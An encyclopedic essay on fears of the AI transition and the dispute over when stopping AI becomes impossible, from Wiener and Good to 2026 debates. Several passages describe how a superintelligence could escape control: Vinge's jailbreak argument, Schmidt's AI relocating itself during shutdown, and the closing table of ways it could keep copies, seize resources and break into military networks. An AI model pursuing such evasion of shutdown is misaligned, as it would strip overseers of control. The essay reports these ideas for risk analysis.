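# Fear of the AI transition and the dispute over when it becomes too late to stop

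## What the transition is and who fears it

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people once thought needed a human mind. Since the 1980s, some technologists have predicted that such systems will overtake humans. Many who expect this now fear the transition itself, because they think that at some date, possibly well before any harm is visible, people will lose the ability to stop or redirect AI. Other researchers see no such deadline and expect AI to change society over decades, with many chances to correct course.

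The practical question is whether a society could stop AI if it decided to tomorrow, and how much longer that would remain possible.

A government could order the small number of companies training more capable AI systems to stop. Withdrawing systems already in use would be much harder, because it would affect everyone who relies on them. Neither order would apply to companies in other countries. In June 2026, in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that if the United States asked China that day to negotiate a pause, there was a 15% chance the talks would produce a well-designed one acceptable to both countries and to most people who work on AI safety. He thought the present US administration was very unlikely to ask.

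### Two transitions

People who talk about "the AI transition" usually conflate two changes: the capability transition, in which AI goes from about as able as people to far more able, and the adoption transition, in which AI moves from the laboratory into common use. A system can complete either one while still far from the other.

In 2005, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil noted in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, that computers were making credit decisions, reading electrocardiograms and landing aircraft. Those programs were in ordinary use, but each could do only its own narrow task.

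The opposite case occurred in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic decided against releasing its newest model, Mythos, warning that people could use it to get past security protections across the internet, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). A system with an unusually dangerous skill existed, but the public did not have access to it. The example is only partial, since skill at breaking into computers is a long way from being far more able than people at everything. The gap between building such a system and releasing it also did not last, because by June Anthropic had made an equally powerful model available to some customers.

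People fear that the capability transition could leave them unable to stop AI, because it may improve faster than they can react or become able to resist them. The adoption transition raises the fear of lock-in, which can happen even if AI never resists anyone. In lock-in, a technology persists because it has become too hard to give up, even if people would not choose it if they were starting over.

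Either route can lead to a point of no return, after which people who want to change the course of AI can no longer do so to a significant degree, whether or not harm has occurred. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, set out the idea in 2020 in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined to its laboratory while rivals prepare to build their own. In another, weak, narrow systems earn so much money across the economy that political opposition blocks any slowdown. Kokotajlo also allowed that people might lose this influence gradually over several years, in which case "point" is a slightly misleading word.

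Alexander uses the same phrase more narrowly, to mean the moment when humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The two definitions can give different dates, because a society could lose the political ability to redirect AI while it still had the physical means to defeat a hostile one.

### The stages of building and spreading AI

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years or decades. Recursive self-improvement could make it fast. In this process, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. In its full form, the loop would run without human researchers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in December 2026 that he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement could be started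 with nothing going wrong for people (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He wanted limits on how fast and how far companies may take it.

Diffusion is the slow social process by which organisations and people take up a technology and rearrange their work around it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, places it last in a sequence. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation turns those methods into products that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion follows as that decision spreads through the economy. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives an example. Building the next large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) is invention, and using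 it to power a better legal research tool is innovation. Diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers.

Even in a slow takeoff, AI can spread through workplaces more slowly than its capabilities grow. Alexander gave even odds that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields would arrive within four years of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave even odds that AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of the same starting point. On those numbers, the capability transition would probably be over while offices were still installing the earlier, human-level systems. The figures are rough, and he called the ten years a naive estimate, based partly on the two decades that personal computers took to spread through workplaces. Someone who waits for human-level AI to become common before deciding whether to stop may find that developers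 have long since built something more capable.

Internal use is a company's use of a model in its own work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Deployment means making an AI system available for real use outside the team that built it. The two can overlap, since a company that gives a new model to all its engineers has arguably deployed it, even though no customer has seen it. Internal use also doesn't fit neatly into the sequence from invention to diffusion, because a model that nobody has turned into a product can still help design its successor.

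That affects where society puts its checkpoints, the stages at which people could still decide to stop or change course. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos was a checkpoint at release. So was President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which, according to ABC News, asked AI companies to share products with the federal government for evaluation before a wider release. Neither prevents a company from using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Altman said in December that limits on recursive self-improvement mattered more to him than a rule that the public gets to use models before companies use them for automated research.

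### How far along each transition is in December 2026

Two AI transitions are under way, one in adoption and one in capability, and neither is complete. OpenAI alone counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), so adoption is well advanced by that measure. But it is hard to judge from user counts how many organisations have rebuilt their work around AI, which is what would make AI hard to withdraw. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists and bankers in October that AI systems now write software better than the vast majority of software engineers (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). By his account, Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's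 first four years. Volume of code is a loose guide to research progress, but AI also does a growing share of AI research. Full recursive self-improvement has not started, and in December Altman described it as a button that somebody has yet to push.

### The Singularity and the Singularitarians

The word "Singularity" in Clark's title is the oldest in this debate. It means the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and human forecasts stop being reliable. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in *Technological Singularity* (1993), describing a point past which people must throw out their old models of the world. Kurzweil used the term more loosely for a future period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly.

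Altman said in July 2026 that the world was "in the singularity", and in December that it was "on the eve" of it. No instrument could detect the Singularity on either account, and Sanders notes that the idea has no agreed threshold or date. It is therefore a poor way to judge when stopping AI becomes impossible. This is one reason to prefer the idea of a point of no return, which refers to something people can or cannot do.

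The word "Singularitarian" has changed its meaning more than once. Mark Plus coined it in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Plus belonged to the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists who hoped to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. They had little patience with dread. More (2001) compiled a glossary of their vocabulary that includes "disasterbation", which means idly fantasizing about catastrophes without considering how likely they are or how to prevent them.

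The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky changed the meaning of "Singularitarian" from a believer to an activist. By his own account, quoted on the Alignment Forum, Plus had not done much with the word, so Yudkowsky asked for ownership of it and got it. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". The definition also required a willingness to share the fate of the rest of humanity, which excluded anyone who wanted a private Singularity that left everyone else behind.

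In 2000, the activist Yudkowsky argued against trying to stop new technologies, which he compared to trying to "steer a car by shooting out the tires". He thought somebody would sooner or later build either a superweapon, most likely through nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules), or a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human. Humanity could choose only which came first, and a superintelligence, unlike a weapon, might have a conscience. He also argued that delay would leave people then alive to die of old age, and that bans would push the work towards rogue states and terrorists.

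In the April 2001 edition, he already admitted that he had once felt sure a superintelligent mind would also be highly ethical, and that matters had since become more complicated. His focus shifted from building powerful AI to making it friendly. Much of the present fear grew out of this shift, and so out of a movement that at first wanted the Singularity as soon as possible.

Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to popularise the word, loosened it again in 2005. He defined a Singularitarian as anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought through what it means for their own life. This definition doesn't require activism or imply fear; Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and gain power over their fates. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* records that later writers extended the label to anyone who predicts a Singularity. In the most useful sense now, which falls between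 belief and activism, a Singularitarian expects a Singularity and believes people should act deliberately to make it go well.

Many who hold the fear today do not use the label. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), the movement fell out of fashion, and some later thinkers, put off by its air of mysticism, dropped its language without clearly giving up its assumptions. Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, for example, uses the newer vocabulary. In 2026 he and his co-authors published a plan for delaying superintelligence, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, presented it as an ordinary policy recommendation.

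Fisher and Severini divide the wider debate into "transformationalists", who believe AI will profoundly alter society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. This division does not quite match the dispute over stopping. A transformationalist may feel no fear. In July, for example, Altman called the Singularity "hugely positive". Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely may still worry that society will become unable to do without the AI it has.

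### The two positions

People who fear an early deadline think the last good chance to stop AI may come before any system has done visible harm, and perhaps before the public has seen the system that poses the danger. AI could advance from human level to far beyond it inside a company, or businesses could come to depend on AI so heavily that no government would dare to interfere. They therefore think people must now create the means to stop AI, while the danger is still only predicted.

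People who see no cause for urgency argue that AI's effects come from its use, which spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, with people and organisations mostly in control throughout, and they reject fast-takeoff scenarios. They think drastic early measures would make matters worse if AI turns out to behave like earlier technologies.

In 2005 Kurzweil illustrated exponential growth with a parable that also fits this dispute well. Lily pads on a lake double in number every few days. The owner sees them covering less than 1% of the water, judges it safe to go on holiday, and returns a few weeks later to a covered lake and dead fish. Seven doublings are enough to do this, since they multiply the pads by 128. The owner could easily have cleared the lake on the day he left, when nothing seemed to need doing. The first camp believes that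 AI is growing like the lily pads. The second doubts that its effects can grow that way, because each office, hospital or court has to decide to adopt it.

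## The argument that the last chance to stop comes early

The owner of the lake could have cleared it all along, but he lost it because he was not looking. The oldest version of the argument for an early deadline concerns the same weakness. It comes from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago on machines that learn, and the journal *Science* published a version the following May.

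### Why a working off switch may not be enough

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener argued that people in charge of a very fast machine "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He treated stopping a machine as a problem of feedback, in which a person acts, senses the result and corrects the next action. To prevent a disaster, people need both the power to change the machine's course and the knowledge of when to use it. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disease, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot sense where their limbs are.

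His simplest example is a bottle factory. The owner programs it for maximum productivity, and it makes bottles that nobody buys. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold stock may have bankrupted him. The machinery is not clever and does not resist, so he could have halted it on any day of those six months. The owner passed the point of no return, without knowing it, on the day the stock outgrew his capital.

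The example also suggests a less drastic remedy than closing the factory, since a weekly count of unsold bottles would have saved him. Wiener asked for something similar when he wrote that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance. He doubted that it would, because he thought automatic programming leaves designers without an effective grasp of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but that could be long after it had finished the job.

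Wiener also doubted that people could always learn from their mistakes. He expected military planners to use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not train on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, it could win on points at the cost of national survival. Engineers usually make a technology safe by fixing it after it fails. Much of the later case for acting early rests on Wiener's observation that this works only when people survive the failure.

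### Samuel's refutation

Newspapers took the warning seriously, and IBM's experts answered it, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. The most important reply, published in *Science* in September 1960, came from Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher whose checkers program Wiener probably had in mind. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer laid down.

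Samuel's own program is a good test of this. A year earlier, he had reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat the person who wrote its program. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of board features that might matter, but did not specify how much each feature counted or whether it helped or hurt. The program learned that by playing, and so developed a strategy that Samuel had not put in and could not match.

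Samuel was right that the program's goal came from a person. He had to specify in advance that having more pieces than the opponent was good. He noted that reversing the sign of that one term would make the program play "give-away" checkers. But the example supports Wiener at least as much as Samuel, because with that sign wrong, more learning would only make the program better at giving pieces away.

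The refutation also misses the point about timing. The bottle factory follows its owner's instructions exactly and still ruins him, because a machine with no will of its own can act faster than the person responsible for it can respond. Samuel's confidence suited the machine he worked with, which usually took about 30 seconds over a move, showed it on console lights and could do nothing worse than lose a game. Wiener was worried about machines whose owners would not get such good feedback.

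Later systems fit Samuel's description even less. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, depends on 175 billion numbers adjusted during training, according to Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*. No programmer chose these numbers one by one or could read through them to see what had been "put in".

Neither man changed his position. Samuel wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Wiener returned to the checkers program in *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated August 1963, and asked whether a creator can play a real game against its own creature, one that the creator might lose. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's late worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified.

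Those twenty years without disaster count against anyone who thought in 1960 that one was close, but they are much weaker evidence about more capable machines. Samuel himself pointed out that Wiener was relaxed about computers in 1952 partly because he expected them to stay severely limited, and could not have foreseen how much faster and more complex they would become.

### From fast machines to machines that improve themselves

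Wiener thought that for a long time the human brain would remain better than any machine at some level of reasoning. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good considered what would happen once that was no longer true. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

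Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, on the condition, quoted in *Technological Singularity*, that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is a strange condition to rely on, because people would need some control over the machine before they could learn from it how to get the rest. If the first machine were not docile, people would have little chance of a second attempt, because each round of redesign would widen the gap between machines and people.

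The weak step in Good's reasoning is his claim that an "explosion" would follow. A machine that designs a better machine starts a chain of improvements, but the chain speeds up only if the designers get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Good's definition of such a machine does not establish that this would happen. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, and nobody did.

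In 1993, Vernor Vinge complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He then argued against the two obvious ways of staying in charge, which are to prevent anyone from building the machine and to lock it up.

Vinge argued that prevention would fail because of competition. Even if every government understood the danger and were terrified of it, work would continue, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that whoever forbids it just lets someone else get there first.

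Vinge argued that confinement would fail because the machine would think much faster than its jailers. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. A jailer who spends one minute reading a message gives the prisoner almost two years to plan the next one. This is an extreme case of Wiener's mismatch of time scales. Vinge also rejected building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.

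The prison story leaves out that the jailers could switch the prisoner off between messages, as they could with a computer though not a person. But a machine that runs for a second and then waits a day for inspection would be far less useful than one that runs freely. Its owners would again be under pressure from rivals to let it run, so Vinge's whole case depends on competition.

Vinge's claim that competition would prevent a halt is more convincing about the early steps toward a superhuman machine than about the last one. If nobody can control such a machine, the country that builds one first wins nothing, and governments that believed Vinge would share a reason to stop. But each earlier step does reward whoever takes it, and no one can be sure which is the last safe one. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting a few parameters.

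Taken literally, his argument leaves no chance to stop the transition, early or late. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, as someone starting an avalanche can choose where it begins. That is a reason to act early to steer the transition rather than to halt it.

### From hurrying to halting

The first people to organise around the idea concluded that they should hurry. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005. He regarded these dates as the probable deadline for getting AI working before someone used nanotechnology to destroy the human race.

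The plan called for supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, and to evade any rules that passed. Yudkowsky suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries so that the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Under a complete ban, the programmers might have to work anonymously and in secret. He hoped this readiness would discourage legislators from passing a ban, since they might see that it would only drive the work abroad.

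That passage is evidence about Vinge's competition argument. A ban can merely move the work elsewhere because developers intend to move it. This was most plausible for the software, which he wanted open-source volunteers to help write and which anyone could copy abroad. He expected to run the final program on rented supercomputers, which a government could have watched more easily.

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to accelerate AI. By 2005, after he had turned to friendly AI, the institute was concentrating on the dangers. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. For years its researchers looked for a way to design AI that would stay friendly as it changed. In January 2024 MIRI announced a shift to policy and public communication, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards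 AI smarter than people until scientists understood such systems much better. It has since analysed which options for a halt disappear with delay. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, put the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

Good changed his mind as well. His 1965 paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. James Barrat reported in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that late in life Good suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", and thought international competition would keep people from preventing it.

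Yudkowsky reversed his remedy but kept much of his reasoning. In both 1999 and 2025, he believed that a coming technology would kill everyone, that little time remained, and that people had to act before the danger was visible. In 1999 he feared nanotechnology and wanted to speed up the development of AI, which he now wants to halt. No nanotechnological war had come by his 2010 deadline, and none has come since. Had his plan worked, fear of a weapon that never arrived would have hastened the creation of the kind of machine he now considers fatal. A mistaken early deadline can therefore do real harm. A mistaken call to halt would do a different kind of harm, mostly years of lost benefits from AI.

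Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, stayed hopeful. *The Singularity Is Near* discusses the dangers at length, including hostile AI, but he rejected "broad relinquishment", or giving up whole fields of technology. He thought enforcing it would take a totalitarian government and would push the work underground. He was open to narrower bans on particular dangerous applications. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expected human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and looked forward to both.

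His optimism depends on his expectation that people will merge with their machines. If the superhuman minds are enhanced people, no separate party takes control, and the loss of an off switch matters less. But this helps only if brain enhancement keeps pace with AI, which so far it has not. Vinge had considered the same route and thought it might be an easier way to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He had hoped to find it clearly safer, but could not say that it was. He wrote that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", with all the competitive habits that evolution gave humans.

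### Why the deadline may come before the takeover

By the early 2020s the argument no longer depended on a predicted date for superintelligence. David Wood, a British futurist, wrote in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* that there is no time to lose in managing the technologies that could lead to it. Once superintelligence existed, he wrote, it would probably be too late to react, because "matters will be out of human hands".

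Wood's second answer follows almost directly from his definition of superintelligence, and anyone who accepts Good's reasoning will accept it. His first answer needs separate support. One of his reasons is that AI with human-level general intelligence could arrive as early as 2030. He did not think this was the most credible forecast, but he thought nobody could easily rule it out. His other reason would hold even if such AI were decades away. A danger thirty years off is already urgent if the world needs thirty years to respond, and safeguards spread slowly because powerful interests have to change direction. Wood compared this with climate change, where serious action came decades after scientists had identified the threat.

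He also explained why people can't wait until the danger is closer. Suppose experts agree that AI lacks seven human abilities, and researchers set out to supply one of them. They might succeed and have six left, find that the ability is harder to supply than they thought, or make a discovery that supplies several of the others too. The number of missing abilities is therefore not a reliable measure of the time left. Transpolitica presents this as a warning against confidence in either direction, so it also applies to anyone who is certain that the deadline is near.

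Daniel Kokotajlo was thinking about careers when he claimed that the date of AI takeover "is not the day the AI takes over". Someone planning ten years of study in order to reduce the risks of AI needs to know when the work would stop being useful, and that could be years before any AI governs anybody. Kokotajlo cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who recommends focusing on when people can still act rather than when the disaster happens. The two can be far apart for a slow-acting danger such as climate change.

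In Kokotajlo's third scenario, AI is very capable only at persuasion, and no system is smarter than a person overall. Factions with more money and data use it to win arguments. Politics becomes so tribal that no company or government will take the risks of AI seriously, and the people who might have raised the alarm may have become worse at seeking the truth.

Only the laboratory scenario is clearly a point of "no return". In that scenario, rivals will deploy dangerous systems before anyone can persuade them not to, and nobody knows how to make a safe one in time. In the other two, people lose influence for political reasons, and political defeats are sometimes temporary. A serious accident, for example, could turn voters against a profitable industry. Those scenarios are final only if AI keeps advancing quickly enough to remove the physical means of stopping it before politics can change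 again.

The date also depends on whose influence counts. Kokotajlo defined it as the day when "we AI risk reducers" can no longer significantly reduce the risk. But a government, an army or a frightened public may still have plenty of influence after a movement has lost its own. The broader definition, under which nobody who wants to change course can do so, is harder to meet and probably gives a later date.

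### A simple model of response time

All these arguments compare how long people need to respond with how long they have. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose that a clear warning appears four doublings of AI capability before people lose control, and that the first of those doublings takes 12 months. Suppose that people need 24 months to notice the warning, agree on a response and carry it out.

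If every doubling takes 12 months, people have 48 months and respond with two years to spare. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, they have 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months and respond six weeks too late. In general, if each doubling takes *r* times as long as the last, they have 12 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³) months.

| Length of each doubling | Months available from the warning | Months left if people wait out the first doubling | Does a 24-month response succeed? |
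|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 48 | 36 | Yes, even after waiting |
| Three quarters of the last | 32.8 | 20.8 | Only if it starts at once |
| Half of the last | 22.5 | 10.5 | No |
| A third of the last | 17.8 | 5.8 | No |

If progress is steady, people can wait a year to see whether the warning was real and still stop in time, but with even mild acceleration that delay turns a success into a failure. In the case where each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last, only 4.5 months remain after two of the four doublings, although the danger still looks half the distance away when measured by capability.

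The break-even value of *r* is about 0.54, so the response fails only narrowly in the halving case. A government that had prepared enough to respond in 22 months would succeed. Earlier detection would help even more. If people noticed the trend one doubling sooner, when a doubling still took 24 months, they would have 46.5 months instead of 22.5.

The model's main assumption is that "capability" is a single measurable quantity. Real systems are uneven. One might be far better than any person at writing software but poor at running a business. People might lose control because of one skill, as in Kokotajlo's persuasion scenario, even if the system's average score looked harmless. Without a common scale, "four doublings away" has no definite meaning, and nobody can use it to estimate the time left.

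The model also assumes that people recognise the warning, which Yudkowsky doubted in an essay on the lack of a fire alarm for AI. It keeps the threshold for losing control fixed, though better defences could raise it and greater dependence on AI could lower it. In the model, the response does nothing until month 24 and then works completely, whereas real governments could take partial measures sooner. The doubling time also can't keep halving for ever, because infinitely many doublings would then fit into 24 months. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would end the trend at some point, but the model doesn't show whether that would happen before or after the fourth doubling.

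### The slow-takeoff objection

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued against the speed-up in progress that the early-deadline argument depends on. He thought it very unlikely that one project in one building would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In his view, useful knowledge consists mostly of many small improvements, which firms discover and then copy, buy or steal from one another. A project that got slightly ahead would therefore still depend on everyone else's work.

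Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is fairly good at it, and that this earlier AI will already be changing the economy. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so a four-year doubling would be obvious.

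If they are right, much of the argument for an early deadline weakens. The researchers in Vinge's scenario would not create superintelligence by accident while adjusting parameters. People would see smaller failures first and could learn from them, which Wiener feared they could not do. It would then be hard to defend the claim that the last chance to stop may pass before any harm is visible.

Defenders of the argument can reply that "slow" here means slow only compared with a few days. Going from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling is still a steep acceleration, and people who needed the full four years to be convinced would start responding when growth was already several times faster. Even Hanson has suggested that after a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, the economy might double in weeks or months, with the growth spread across many firms.

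Because of that spread, no single laboratory takes the world by surprise, but shutting one down would not stop the process. Kokotajlo's scenario of profitable, weak systems is a slow takeoff, and he thought people might lose their influence years before world output doubled in a four-year period. Such a world would have many warnings, but many companies and workers would stand to lose if anyone acted on them.

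Christiano thought even a slow takeoff could be dangerous. In 2019 he described how people could gradually hand decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, such as reported profits or recorded crime, while losing the ability to notice or correct what the targets leave out. Wiener had described a similar problem, in which a factory programmed to maximize production could bankrupt its owner with unsellable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it.

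## The argument for waiting until AI is deployed

If takeoff is slow, people may get many warnings before they lose control of AI. Researchers who see no need to hurry often expect a slow takeoff, but they give different reasons for waiting, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. Some think nobody can do useful work on the danger without at least a rough design for a system that could cause it. Others expect several chances to stop such a system before it can do serious damage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's harms come from its use, which spreads slowly enough for society to respond.

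### Waiting for a design

Andrew Ng, who built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle and overcrowd Mars, he explained, and the problem would then be urgent, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He made the comparison in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub listed on 27 February 2015. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he used it again at a conference in March 2016.

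In 2015, Ng drew his evidence from machine translation. Programs had been trained on nearly all the matching English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. The inference was reasonable at the time, but progress since then suggests that human-level AI is much less than centuries away. That progress is weaker evidence about whether such AI would turn on people.

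Ng has kept the same conclusion since 2015, but his reason for it has changed. He argued then that the problem was too distant to work on, and later that there was almost certainly no problem. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction over a century were roughly one in 10 million (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He also accused large companies of hyping fear to win rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science". The later argument needs much stronger evidence than the first, because it is supposed to hold even if human-level AI arrives next year. The companies' motives are not evidence for it, since a company can profit from a true warning.

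Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar demand in May 2024. A researcher leaving OpenAI had urged people to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that they first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a longer version, in which he compares worrying about superhuman AI now to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they did cars and aircraft, by repeated refinement. He thinks mistakes along the way might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity.

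LeCun's comparison is a much stronger argument against early technical work than against early preparation to halt AI. Nobody in 1920 could have tested the turbine blades of an engine that nobody had designed. But countries had already signed a convention on air navigation in Paris in 1919, without needing to know anything about jets. Governments could likewise prepare to halt AI before anyone knows how a dangerous system would work, for example by keeping track of large computing centres and negotiating with one another.

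The argument for waiting also depends on LeCun's belief that progress will be gradual. If the first workable design were already dangerous, people who had waited for it would have little time left. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into their premises, lists LeCun's forecast that superintelligence will come through a series of slightly smarter systems. He also thinks that people have little reason to build a desire to dominate into AI, and that each person's AI assistant will block manipulative messages from other systems, much as a spam filter does.

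LeCun, who has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, has not changed his position. In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Later that month he argued in Seoul against slowing AI development, because AI evolves gradually in many fields and so cannot suddenly produce a system able to rule humanity. *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026), a Korean report of the event, also reports him saying that present AI only reproduces knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software. That is a large exception, because much of AI research consists of mathematics and software.

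The Swedish computer scientist Stefan Arnborg gave a historical reason for patience in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Problems* (May 6, 2023). He wrote that it was "not too late" because governments typically regulate a technology after its abuse has become a nuisance. He had in mind fairly ordinary abuses, such as crime committed with AI and insecure computer systems, which people can survive and then regulate. Arnborg thought the Singularity was probably possible but "certainly not near". He was closer to the other camp in wanting heavy-handed regulation of the development of general AI if the claims of leading AI experts were more than fantasy.

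Legislators sometimes act before abuse occurs. Constantin points out that a recital of the European Union's AI Act lists loss of human control among the risks of the most capable models, along with models that make copies of themselves. The EU included these risks before anyone had lost control of a superhuman system. It is unclear whether the resulting obligations would prevent such a loss.

### Counting on later checkpoints

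A person can accept that superintelligence is possible and dangerous and still see no reason to hurry, provided people will have enough opportunities to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a brief version of this argument in *Enlightenment Now*, writing that the way to deal with the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent and tamperproof computer was "straightforward: don't build one".

The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors gave a longer version of the argument in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would at first need people for electricity, chips and data centres, much as people need plants for oxygen, and would presumably know this. In their view, it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which people would have many chances to reconsider before they built it. People could also refuse to build autonomous weapons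 of mass destruction that it could seize.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, trusted people to act even later. At a conference in Stockholm in 2016, he asked, rhetorically, whether people would notice computers trying to destroy them and start turning the machines off. Gizmodo's *This Is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* reports that he then imagined a race between people switching off computers and an AI moving itself elsewhere. He seems to have assumed that people would win.

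Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned these remarks into a formal argument. They did not claim that any one of the critics would accept all of it. Its premises are:

1. An AI can threaten humanity as a superintelligence only after its development has passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, control over the resources it needs, the automation of the economy, its access to weapons and the ability to shut it down.
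3. At every checkpoint that people encounter, they have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the threat by deciding well at these opportunities. Swoboda and colleagues object to each checkpoint in turn.

| Checkpoint | Why people might fail there, according to Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build a superintelligence | People may not recognise what they are about to build, or may not agree to forbid it |
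| Controlling its resources | It could make money in financial markets and persuade people to help it |
| Deciding whether to automate the economy | It could manipulate the economic and technical systems that already exist |
| Keeping it away from weapons | It could break into military networks |
| Shutting it down | It could keep copies elsewhere, or be so embedded in power grids and banks that a shutdown would cause widespread disruption |

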